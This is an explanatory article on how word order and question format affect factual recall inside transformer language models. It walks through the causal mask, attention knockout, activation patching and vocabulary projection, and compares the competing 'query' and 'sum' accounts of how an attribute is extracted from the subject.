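# How word order and question format affect factual recall in language models

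## Three ways to ask for the same fact, and what each position can compute

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Factual recall is the model's ability to continue a text with a true piece of information that the text does not contain, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The model has to draw this information from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Interpretability researchers study what neural networks compute internally, including how a model recalls facts and whether it does so the same way each time.

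Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, use the triple (France, capital-of, Paris), where France is the subject, "capital of" the relation and Paris the attribute. A prompt, the text that a user gives to the model, supplies the subject and the relation, and the model supplies the attribute. The same fact fits several prompt formats:

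- "France's capital is" is a subject-first prompt, because the subject precedes the word for the relation.
- "The capital of France is" is a relation-first prompt.
- "Q: What is the capital of France? A:" has the question-answer format, which poses a question and leaves a place for the answer.

The two unfinished statements are both cloze prompts, meaning that the attribute is simply their next word.

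Elhelo and colleagues point out that a well-designed knowledge base answers "What is the capital of France?" and "The capital of France is ___" from a single source. A language model has no built-in step that turns the two requests into a common query. It works on the words in the order given, and that order limits what it can compute at each word. The model can produce "Paris" for both prompts through quite different computations.

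### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "France" is normally one token, but rarer names are split into several. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes the four tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea. The model replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Geva and colleagues examined GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers).

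Each position in the prompt has a vector at every layer, its hidden state. A layer changes this state by addition:

x_i^l = x_i^(l-1) + a_i^l + m_i^l

Here x_i^l is the hidden state at position i after layer l, a_i^l is the output of that layer's attention sublayer, and m_i^l is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, a small feed-forward network. Both sublayers only add to the hidden state, so we can picture each position as a channel that runs from the embedding to the last layer, with every sublayer reading from it and writing into it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call this channel the residual stream and credit the view to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

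An MLP sublayer updates the state at each position using only that state. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. An attention sublayer has several heads. At each position, each head compares the state there with the states at the positions it can read and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then takes a weighted average of those states, applies a linear transformation, and adds the result to the state at the current position.

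After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model predicts the next word using only the hidden state at the final position. In "The capital of France is", the final position is "is". Information computed at "France" can affect the answer only if attention carries it to "is".

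### What the causal mask permits

The weight that a head gives to position j when it updates position i is

A_ij = softmax over j of ( q_i · k_j / √d + M_ij )

where q_i and k_j are vectors that the head computes from the states at i and j in the layer below, and d is their length. The last term, M_ij, is the causal mask. It equals zero when j ≤ i and minus infinity when j > i, and a score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero. Every position therefore reads itself and the positions to its left, and nothing to its right.

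Adding layers does not give a position access to later tokens. The embedding at position i depends only on token i. If the state at every position after some layer depends only on the tokens up to that position, the same is true after the next layer, because attention at position i mixes only the states at positions 1 to i, and the MLP then works on position i alone. The same reasoning applies to every layer above. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write this result as h_t = f(x_1, …, x_t), where h_t is the hidden state at position t. They add that later tokens can read earlier states but cannot update them.

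The hidden state at "France" is identical at every layer in the prompts "France's capital is" and "France's currency is". It can hold Paris, the euro and the French language together, and measurements suggest that early layers do add many attributes to the subject's state, a process called subject enrichment. But the state cannot favor Paris in response to the word "capital", which comes later. Attribute extraction, the step that selects the requested attribute from those stored about the subject, must therefore happen after "France". The earliest candidate is "capital", the first position with access to both the subject and the relation, and the final position is another.

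In "The capital of France is", the relation word "capital" comes before the subject, so the model can use it when processing "France", starting with the first layer's attention. The model could identify Paris at "France" and then copy it to the final position. It could also gather many attributes at "France", much as it does in the subject-first prompt, and select the capital at the final position, which also has access to "capital". Or it could move only the country's identity to the final position and compute the capital there in later layers, which is known as argument passing. The attention mask allows all three, so experiments are needed to determine which one a trained model uses. The same three are possible in the question-answer format, since "capital" precedes "France" there too.

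With one token for each word or punctuation mark, the three prompts compare as follows.

| | Subject-first | Relation-first | Question-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | France's capital is | The capital of France is | Q: What is the capital of France? A: |
| Number of tokens | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| First token | France | The | Q |
| Position of the subject | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Text readable at the subject | France | The capital of France | Q: What is the capital of France |
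| Earliest position that can read subject and relation | 3 ("capital") | 4 ("France") | 8 ("France") |
| Final position | 4 ("is") | 5 ("is") | 11 (the colon) |
| Steps from subject to final position | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Can extraction happen at the subject? | No | Yes | Yes |

When a subject's name has several tokens, its last token position corresponds to "France" in the table. It is the only subject position that can attend to the whole name. At "Piet", the model cannot distinguish Pietro Mennea from other names that start the same way. Only the final position of the prompt can attend to the whole prompt, which is why Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked there for a representation of the relation.

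The "No" in the table applies only when the prompt stands alone. If a user first writes "Germany's capital is Berlin" and then "France's capital is", the word "capital" comes before "France", so the model's state at "France" can include the relation even though the prompt puts the subject first. An instruction at the start of a chat that mentions capitals would have the same effect.

How much the causal mask lowers accuracy depends on the task. Ok and Lee tested 21 models with causal attention on multiple-choice reading comprehension. Average accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came before the question and answer options, but 54.54% when it came last, because the states at the options could then contain nothing about the passage. In models with bidirectional attention, such as BERT, the gap was close to zero. FalconMamba-7B, which processes text left to right but uses no softmax attention,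 had a larger gap of 18.5 points, so processing direction seems to matter more than attention as such.

The final position could attend to the whole prompt in either order, but the models still didn't make up the loss. Ok and Lee say the mask constrains the representation, not the prediction, because a good enough computation at the last token could in principle compensate. Order probably affects factual recall less than reading comprehension. A passage is new to the model each time, whereas the attributes of France are stored in the parameters, and the model can add them to the subject's state before any word for the relation appears. The derivation also applies to recall, but the size of the gap may differ.

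### Blocking, swapping and reading internal states

Researchers find out which route a model takes by intervening in the computation or inspecting it partway through. Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another in chosen layers, by setting M_ij in the formula above to minus infinity for a pair that the causal mask would allow. If the probability of "Paris" drops sharply when "is" can't attend to "France" in layers 25 to 33, for example, then the prediction depends on information that travels along that connection in those layers. Geva and colleagues, who introduced the method for factual recall, stress that it locates where critical information propagates, not where it is stored.

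Knockout can miss information that has already crossed in an earlier layer, a problem Geva and colleagues call leakage. They therefore blocked windows of consecutive layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Word order also complicates the comparison of knockout results. In the relation-first prompt "The capital of France is", no token stands between "France" and "is", so the knockout closes the only path from the subject to the answer. In the subject-first prompt "France's capital is", information about France can still pass through "'s" and "capital" after the same knockout. A smaller effect in the subject-first prompt would therefore not prove that the subject matters less there.

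Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one saved from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one, and checks whether the prediction shifts from Rome toward Paris. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the landmark matters. The difference between the two prompts determines what patching can locate. If both prompts name the Colosseum, but one ends in "the city of" and the other in "the country of", patching shows where the model determines which attribute to give.

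The direction of the swap also matters. Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one (denoising) tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying from the corrupted run into the intact one (noising) tests whether the activation is necessary for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that requires input from both A and B. Restoring A alone doesn't restore the output, because B is still corrupted, so denoising misses A. Corrupting A alone breaks the output, so noising finds it. If C needs only one of the two inputs, denoising finds A and noising misses it.

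Studies of recall mostly use knockout to find where needed information travels and patching to find where a state is sufficient to produce an answer. The two methods can give quite different impressions of the same mechanism. Ok and Lee applied both to their order effect. With the passage first, blocking information flow from the passage to the options cut accuracy from 69.26% to 42.46%. With the passage last, patching in option states from the passage-first run at the middle and later layers raised accuracy from 54.54% to 60.49%, which closed about 40% of the gap between the two orders. The connection from passage to options was therefore necessary for full accuracy, but restoring the option states in those layers was not enough to recover it.

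In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) used patching in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, on eight kinds of fill-in-the-blank prompt, including ones about the capitals of France and Japan. In the early and middle layers, replacing the state at the subject with the one from the other prompt switched the answer, for instance from Paris to Tokyo, in 90–100% of cases, while the same replacement at the final position worked in only about 2.4%. In the late layers the pattern reversed, and patching worked in 88–97% of cases at the final position and 2–4% at the subject. Agarwal concludes that information about the subject is available early at its own position but controls the output only after it reaches the final position.

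That result leaves open where extraction happens, because a state taken from "The capital of Japan is" would produce "Tokyo" whether it held only the identity of Japan or the model had already extracted the capital at that position. A donor prompt with a different relation can separate the two cases. Suppose we take the state at "Japan" in "The language of Japan is" and insert it at "France" in "The capital of France is". The answer "Tokyo" would mean that the state carried the country and the model extracted the capital afterwards, in a later layer or at another position. The answer "Japanese" would mean that the model had already extracted the language at the subject before the point of the swap.

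The simplest of the three tools is vocabulary projection, which leaves the model's computation unchanged. It applies the unembedding to a hidden state from the middle of the model, as if that state came from the last layer, and shows which tokens score highest. Geva and colleagues did this at the last subject position for "Joe Montana" in GPT-J, and at layer 22 the top tokens included "football", "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback". The method also works on the output of a single sublayer, which helps identify the layer where an attribute first becomes prominent. The projection is only approximate, and it is least reliable in early layers.

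A high score proves that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because later layers may not read it. "Paris" at the top of the list for "France" in a relation-first prompt would not prove extraction either, since Paris may be the attribute that the model associates most strongly with France. If "euro" replaces "Paris" at the top when the prompt is "The currency of France is", the relation has affected the state.

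### Circuits, and what else a change of wording alters

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think performs a task. They judge it by its faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behavior remains when they disable everything outside the circuit.

Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers who report a circuit typically do not claim it is the smallest subset of components that can do the task, and that a patching result covers only the kind of prompts used in the experiment. Patching detects components that respond to the difference between two prompts. Comparing "The capital of France is" with "The capital of Japan is" will find components that handle the country but miss any that handle the wording, because the wording is the same in both runs. A circuit built from such pairs could therefore depend on the prompt format without the experiment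 revealing it.

Comparing formats directly brings other difficulties, because reversing subject and relation also changes which token comes first. In "France's capital is", the subject comes first, and Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-style models, blocking attention to the first position typically does substantial damage, whichever token is there. Some of the subject's apparent importance in subject-first prompts may therefore come from being in the first position.

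The end of the prompt can change too. The two cloze prompts about France both end in "is", but "Beats Music is owned by" ends in "by" and its reversal, "The owner of Beats Music is", does not. The question-answer prompt ends in a colon. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) use templates that include all three of the France formats and find that recall depends heavily on the last few words before the answer. The distance from the subject to the final position also changes, but it doesn't track word order. It is three tokens in both the subject-first and the question-answer prompts and one in the relation-first prompt. Researchers who find a difference between two formats have to rule out these causes before they can attribute it to the relation coming first.

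The causal-mask argument leaves two questions open. When the relation comes first, does the model extract the attribute at the subject, or still at a later position, as it must when the subject comes first? And does a circuit found on one format explain, or even predict, the model's behavior on another?

Knowing where a model extracts a fact doesn't tell us which components extract it, or vice versa. A model applies the same attention heads and MLP weights at every position, so the head that extracts Paris at "is" in one prompt could do the same at "France" in another. The model could also extract the fact at the final position in two formats but use different heads for each.

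## How attention reads an attribute from the subject

Geva and colleagues describe factual recall as three steps. First, early MLP sublayers add many attributes to the state at the last subject position. Next, information about the relation reaches the final position. Attention heads in the upper layers then carry the requested attribute from the subject to the final position. The evidence comes from GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), and studies of newer models have revised parts of the account.

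The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements with the last word missing. Geva and colleagues sampled prompts that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, so their account covers only successful recall. Some prompts begin with the subject, as in "Beats Music is owned by", and others put it later, as in "The headquarter of WWE is in". When an attribute had several tokens, the researchers looked only at the first, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

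### The relation reaches the final position first

Geva and colleagues blocked the final position's attention to different parts of the prompt to find out when information from each part reaches it. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, with most of the effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject, whichever comes first in the prompt.

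When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject but not to the first position, the probability fell by at most 40%, so some of that 60% reflects the models' dependence on the first position. They also tested the subject's tokens one at a time in GPT-2 XL. The prediction usually survived if the final position could still read the last subject token, but the answer typically lost 50–100% of its probability if it could read only an earlier one.

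### What the subject's state contains

Geva and colleagues measured subject enrichment with a score they call the attributes rate. For each subject they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs, kept those that mention the subject by its exact name, and split them into tokens. They then removed common words and very short fragments, which left about 1,100 candidate attributes per subject. Next they projected the subject's hidden state onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of those 50 tokens that appear among the candidates:

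attributes rate = |top 50 tokens ∩ candidate attributes| / 50

For example, if 20 of the top 50 tokens for Joe Montana were among the candidates, the rate would be 40%. In both models, the rate at the last subject position rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was much lower at the subject's first token, the token after the subject and the final position. The average of the subject's token embeddings had a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers must add most of the attributes.

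The rate measures association, so a token can count toward it without being true of the subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

To see which sublayers add the attributes, Geva and colleagues set the output of ten consecutive sublayers to zero at the last subject position and measured the rate again at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing early MLP sublayers lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention sublayers lowered it by less than 30%.

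That division of labor does not hold in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that in the Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recall than the MLPs do.

Enrichment may also finish earlier than the attributes rate suggests. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's state at a given layer, passed that same state to all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, this layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The attributes rate in the GPT models keeps rising long after the equivalent depth. Much of what the upper layers add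 to the subject's state may therefore be irrelevant to the answer, although the two studies used different models.

Hochman and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of layers that has to process the subject. This set usually contained several layers, which were not all consecutive in 33% of cases in Llama and 79% in Qwen. In about 80% of cases they found another set that also worked, usually deeper and longer, but they could not tell whether the models normally use these alternatives. A fact therefore doesn't seem to be stored in any single layer.

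Most of their prompts put the relation first, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". A state that is enough to produce the answer by layer 5 may therefore hold many facts about Merkel or mainly her language, and we can't tell which by freezing it.

### When extraction counts as extraction

After enrichment, the subject's state contains far more information than is needed to complete the prompt. To test whether attention picks out the right attribute, Geva and colleagues projected the output of each attention sublayer at the final position onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction event when the top token matched the model's final prediction. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with an event in at least one layer.

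| Extraction rate | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sublayers | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| MLP sublayers | 31.3% | 41% |
| Attention, with the subject's tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, with all non-subject tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |

The attention events occurred in the same upper layers where blocking the subject impaired recall the most. Attention is the more common route, but the MLP events suggest that argument passing may also occur.

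Geva and colleagues tested whether attention simply copies the top-ranked token from the subject's state. At each extraction event, they looked up the attribute's rank in that state. The average rank was 999.5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, whereas the attribute ranks first in the attention output by definition. Simple copying therefore cannot explain the overall result, although the attribute may already have ranked near the top in many cases.

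Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention sublayers an early version of the subject's state, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Using early versions of the other tokens' states reduced the rate less.

Finally, they looked for facts in the parameters of the attention heads. A head applies one fixed matrix to every state it reads. Multiplying this matrix by the embeddings on both sides gives a table of which output tokens the head promotes for each input token. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the attribute among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL links "iPod" to "Apple". Attention therefore seems to store some associations as well as moving what the MLPs have added.

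### Recall as a sum of partial answers

Geva and colleagues interpret the state at the final position as a query in which the relation determines which attribute the model takes from the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, propose a simpler mechanism. Some components raise the scores of many attributes of the subject, others raise the scores of many attributes that fit the relation, and the correct answer scores highest because both groups raise its score.

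They studied Pythia-2.8b on 106 handwritten prompts. All ten templates put the subject before the relation, as in "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", so the relation cannot affect the model's state at "Jordan".

Their main tool is direct logit attribution. Because sublayers only add to the final state and the unembedding is linear, the score of each token (its logit) is a sum of separate contributions too, apart from a normalization step. The output of an attention head is itself a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so Chughtai and colleagues could split it further. What head h takes from position j contributes

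A_ij · x_j · W_h · W_U

to the scores, where A_ij is the attention weight from the final position i to position j, x_j the normalized state at j, W_h the fixed matrix of the head and W_U the unembedding. Adding this up over the subject's tokens and over the relation's tokens shows how much of a head's contribution comes from each.

The heads fell into three groups. Subject heads take more than ten times as much of the correct answer's score from the subject's tokens as from the relation's tokens. They often supply an attribute other than the one requested. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and raise the scores of a range of sports or countries largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads draw on both sources. The MLPs at the final position, much like relation heads, raise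 the scores of many attributes of the requested type without favoring the correct one.

Across the dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. Their importance varied with the relation. Removing the direct contribution of the subject heads raised the model's loss by 17% for sports but by 250% for the countries of landmarks. For the main nutrient in a food, removing the relation heads raised the loss by 11%.

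In an invented example of such a sum, the prompt is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and each number is the amount a component adds to a token's score.

| Component | basketball | Chicago | tennis | games | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | Chicago |
| Relation head | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | tennis |
| Mixed head | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | games |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | tennis |
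| Sum | 6.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 | basketball |

No single component ranks basketball first, but their sum does, by 2.2 points. If these four tokens were the only candidates, the softmax would give basketball a probability of about 81%.

Something similar happens inside a real mixed head in Pythia-2.8b. For the same prompt, the head's contribution from the relation's tokens ranks "games" (1.08) just above "basketball" (1.03). Adding its contribution from the subject's tokens puts "basketball" (1.43) above "games" (1.35).

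More generally, suppose some components add s to the score of every attribute of the subject, and others add r to every attribute that fits the relation. The correct answer belongs to both sets and gets s + r, while its rivals get s or r. Its lead over the closest rival is therefore the smaller of s and r. Two unselective signals can together pick out the correct answer, provided that only one attribute belongs to both sets.

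*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a formal construction of this kind for a model with one attention layer and no MLPs. One head reads the relation and raises the score of every attribute of that type, and another reads the subject and filters out attributes that don't belong to it. The construction proves that attention alone can recall facts this way, though trained models may recall them differently.

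### Query or sum?

A head's matrix is fixed, so in a subject-first prompt the relation can only change how much attention the head pays to the subject. Suppose a head reads nationalities. If the model works by query, this head should attend to "Michael Jordan" when the prompt is about his country and mostly not when it is about his sport. If the model works by summing, the head contributes "USA" in both cases, and other components favor sports when the prompt is about his sport.

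Most of Geva and colleagues' results fit both descriptions. They projected the output of a whole attention sublayer, which is the sum of its heads' outputs. If the subject head and the relation head from the invented example sit in the same layer, their joint output gives basketball 3.5, Chicago 2.5, tennis 2.0 and games 1.5. This counts as an extraction event for basketball, though neither head alone ranks it highest. Blocking the subject leaves tennis on top, and blocking the relation leaves Chicago on top, so either block removes the event. Geva and colleagues likewise measured lower extraction rates when they blocked the subject or the relation.

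The relation's arriving first is somewhat easier to explain if it acts as a query, because it has to be at the final position before it can direct attention to the subject. A sum is the same in any order, so it is compatible with the relation arriving first but doesn't explain why it does.

Differences between the models are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Chughtai and colleagues also briefly examined GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and found subject, relation and mixed heads in both.

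In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) studied individual attention heads in GPT-2 XL, again with CounterFact prompts. Their method starts from the idea that an activation encodes whatever is common to all the inputs that produce it. They trained a second language model to generate texts that might have produced a given head's output. They then ran these texts through GPT-2 XL and kept the ones whose activations were close to the original. If the remaining texts are about various Czech people and places but involve different relations, the head's output encodes "Czech" and nothing about the relation.

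They applied this to 25 heads in the upper half of the model that contribute often at the final position. Six almost always carried information only about the relation, five only about the subject, and the others varied from prompt to prompt. The heads that read the subject tended to move its best-known attribute, regardless of the relation in the prompt. In one case, a head's output encoded "soccer" when that was the right answer, but the output was nearly the same when the prompt was about which language the person speaks. In another, a head supplied "audio-related" when the question was who owned the product.

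Huang and colleagues found no reliable evidence among these heads that the relation determines what the model reads from the subject. They note that the extraction events of Geva and colleagues could come from a sum. Because they examined only 25 heads, they don't rule out queries. Their prompts mixed the two word orders, and in relation-first prompts the relation could have changed the subject's state before any head read it. A head unaffected by the relation is therefore more surprising in those prompts than in subject-first ones.

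Their finding about best-known attributes may also explain why attention in GPT-2 XL still ranked the right answer first for 31.5% of the prompts when all non-subject tokens were blocked. Many of these prompts may have asked for the attribute most closely tied to the subject. In relation-first prompts, though, the subject's state could also have held some information about the relation.

The wrong answers in Pythia-2.8b also suggest that the model adds separate contributions from the subject and the relation. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", France ranks first, Belgium second and Paris third. Belgium fits only the relation, and Paris fits only the subject. Paris is weak evidence, because any component that promotes France may also promote Paris. "CBE", a British honor that Stephen Hawking received, is stronger evidence because it has little to do with the correct answer when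 the prompt asks for his university, yet it ranks about thirtieth among all tokens.

Still, Chughtai and colleagues found some heads that behave like a query. One head attends more to the subject when the answer should be a country or a city. They found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and considered the mechanism relatively unimportant in their data.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested this less directly, with newer models. They trained linear classifiers to identify which of five relations a prompt asked about, using the outputs of attention heads just before the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers were right 91% of the time with the full outputs, but only 65% with the part that the heads had read from the subject's last token. Guessing would give 20%. Most of the clear information about the relation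 therefore came from other tokens, as we would expect from a sum. The 65% accuracy doesn't prove that the relation guided what the heads read from the subject, because the subject alone hints at the relation. For example, a film is more likely to have a director than a mother. The relation also came before the subject in these prompts, which began with the whole sentence with blanks.

A plain sum can give a wrong answer when two relations have the same type of answer. Mozart was born in Salzburg and died in Vienna. If the subject heads raise the scores of both cities, and the relation heads raise the scores of cities in general, the model will give the same answer for the birthplace and the place of death. To answer both correctly, it needs something that treats the two relations differently, such as a query or a later MLP that combines subject and relation. Chughtai and colleagues mostly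 chose clear categories such as sports and countries, and never asked for two attributes of the same type about one subject.

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, came closer to this case with subject-first prompts such as "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is" in Llama 2 7B. The state at the subject favored neither Maria nor Leopold, as the causal mask requires. The model began to favor the correct parent at the relation word and at the final position, where Yu and colleagues attribute the choice to deeper attention and MLP layers that combine Mozart's features with the relation. A sum could still handle mothers and fathers by raising women's or men's names, but this approach would work less well for birthplaces and places of death.

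The evidence so far suggests that a sum is a large part of how models recall well-known facts whose answers have a clear type, at least in Pythia-2.8b and GPT-2 XL. The evidence is weaker for relations that share a type of answer, and none of these studies rules out queries.

### What the measurements can miss

Almost all these results depend on vocabulary projection, which is less accurate in early layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why the attributes rate rises with depth. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the projection is more accurate.

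Projection also shows only what a component adds directly to the scores. Huang and colleagues note that a head may add information that a later component uses, and that this information need not resemble any word in the vocabulary. The percentages that Chughtai and colleagues report for heads and MLPs leave out these indirect effects. A head that influences where later heads attend could therefore be essential to a query mechanism and still have a share near zero.

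Knockout can miss subject information that travels through the relation's tokens in subject-first prompts. Chughtai and colleagues found an example in the larger Pythia-6.9b, where a head raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. When they blocked attention from those tokens to the subject, the head raised the same set of sports for every athlete. Without the block, information about the athlete had already moved into the words "plays the sport of". A head that attends only to the relation's tokens may therefore still pass on facts about the subject.

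## What changes when the relation comes before the subject

In "The capital of France is", the model can use the word "capital" when it processes "France". In "France's capital is", the causal mask prevents this because "capital" comes later. Trained models don't necessarily use this extra context, and only a few studies compare the two orders directly. Most either average results across both orders or use only one.

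### The relation matters more, and in more layers

Geva and colleagues repeated their knockout experiment with the prompts split by word order. One group began with the subject, as in "Beats Music is owned by". The other contained all remaining prompts, such as "The headquarter of WWE is in". In both groups, information about the subject reached the final position in the same range of layers. Blocking the relation did more damage, and across more layers, when the relation came first.

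The comparison depends on what counts as the relation. Geva and colleagues counted every token outside the subject as part of the relation, except the prompt's final token. If each word is one token, the two example prompts divide as follows.

| | Subject first | Relation first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Beats Music is owned by | The headquarter of WWE is in |
| Subject tokens | Beats, Music | WWE |
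| Tokens that count as the relation | is, owned | The, headquarter, of, is |
| Final position | by | in |
| First position belongs to | the subject | the relation |
| Relation tokens that can read the subject | is, owned | is |

Blocking the relation removes two tokens in the first prompt and four in the second, including "The", which carries no information about the relation. The last row should have the opposite effect. In the Beats Music prompt, both relation tokens can hold information about the subject, so blocking them may also cut off some of that information. That would make the relation look more important in subject-first prompts, so it can't explain the difference that Geva and colleagues measured.

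### The first position as a confound

Geva and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' general dependence on the first position in the prompt. The drop from blocking that position counts toward whichever comes first, the relation or the subject.

The likely reason is that a head's attention weights must sum to one. A head with nothing useful to read still has to put its weight somewhere, and many heads put it on the first position, which researchers call an attention sink. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.70 to the first position, 0.20 to the subject and 0.10 to another token. If we block the first position, the softmax scales the other two weights up to 0.67 and 0.33. The head then passes on more than three times as much from the subject as usual, which can hurt the prediction even if the first position held nothing the model needed. Consistent with this explanation, the extraction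 rate fell to zero in both models when Geva and colleagues let the final position read only the first position.

They then repeated the knockout without blocking the first position, this time for both word orders together. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, blocking the relation now lowered the probability by less than 5%, down from about 20%. This change can only come from the relation-first prompts, because in subject-first prompts the first position never belonged to the relation. If half the prompts put the relation first, the drop for those prompts must have shrunk by about 30 percentage points or more. The first position therefore explains much of the relation's extra effect in those layers.

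The attention sink may not explain the whole difference. The simplest test would be to split the results of this second experiment by word order, which Geva and colleagues did not do. A cleaner test would put the same beginning-of-text token before every prompt and leave it unblocked in all conditions, so that neither the subject nor the relation comes first. If the relation still mattered more when it came before the subject, the first position could not be the reason. If the difference disappeared, the attention sink would be a sufficient explanation. A neutral preamble such as "Here is a fact:" would also work, as long as it doesn't hint at the relation. Chughtai and colleagues began their prompts with "Fact:", but they tested only subject-first prompts.

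### Which words carry the relation

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defined the relation more narrowly. They hand-marked the words that express it, such as "currency" in "The official currency of Brazil is called the", and blocked attention to only those words. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the damage to recall occurred in layers 10 to 20 whether they blocked the subject or the relation. Some of the early effect in the GPT models may therefore come from words that don't express the relation, though it could also be due to differences between the models.

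Lu and colleagues used prompts in six languages. Most of the English prompts put the relation first, while the Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones put the subject first. For example, the Chinese prompt about Brazil reads literally "Brazil's official currency is". The knockout results were very similar for English and for the other five languages combined, but this is weak evidence about word order because those five include French and Spanish, which mostly follow the English order. The model also answered 46% of the French and 36% of the Spanish test prompts correctly, but only 2–10% of those in the three Asian languages. If the combined results rely mainly on correct answers, the subject-first languages barely affect them.

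Lu and colleagues also removed the five attention heads that matter most for each relation in English. This substantially lowered accuracy on non-English prompts that the model had previously answered correctly. Some heads therefore work in several languages, but this result also pools prompts with both word orders.

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, kept the broad definition and tested three multilingual models. Subject information reached the final position in later layers, much as in GPT-2 XL, but the other tokens mattered in both early and late layers. Their influence peaked early and again late in EuroLLM and mT5. In XGLM it was strongest early but remained important to the end. They conclude that this kind of knockout cannot determine the path of the relation, because the blocked tokens may also carry other information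 the model needs, such as which language to answer in.

### The relation's lead over the subject

If the relation reaches the final position before the subject does, word order might change the gap between them. Wang and colleagues measured this with a form of activation patching. They added noise to the embeddings of either the subject or the relation, which made the correct answer less likely. They then restored one hidden state at a time to its original value and recorded how much of the lost probability returned.

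Their main template puts the subject first, as in "Given France, the capital of this country is". In Mistral 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, they found three stages at the final position. Restoring a state in layers 0 to 3 had no effect. Restoring one in layers 4 to 15 helped when the noise was on the relation but not on the subject, and restoring one from layer 16 onward helped in both cases. A Llama chat model of similar size showed the same three stages, with the relation-only stage in layers 9 to 15.

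The separation is clear enough that a relation can be moved from one prompt to another without its subject. Wang and colleagues copied the final position's states, from the first layer up to a chosen end layer, into a prompt with a different subject and relation. For example, states from a prompt about the capital of France might be copied into one about the currency of Germany. If the copied states carry only the relation, the answer should be "Berlin", and if they also carry the subject, it should be "Paris". For capitals, answers like "Berlin" appeared in 88.3% of cases when the end layer was between 9 and 17, and answers like "Paris" appeared in 94.1% of cases when it was between 18 and 32.

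To test word order, they repeated the noise experiment with two relation-first templates:

- "If I want to know the capital of France, the answer is"
- "Tell me that the capital of France is"

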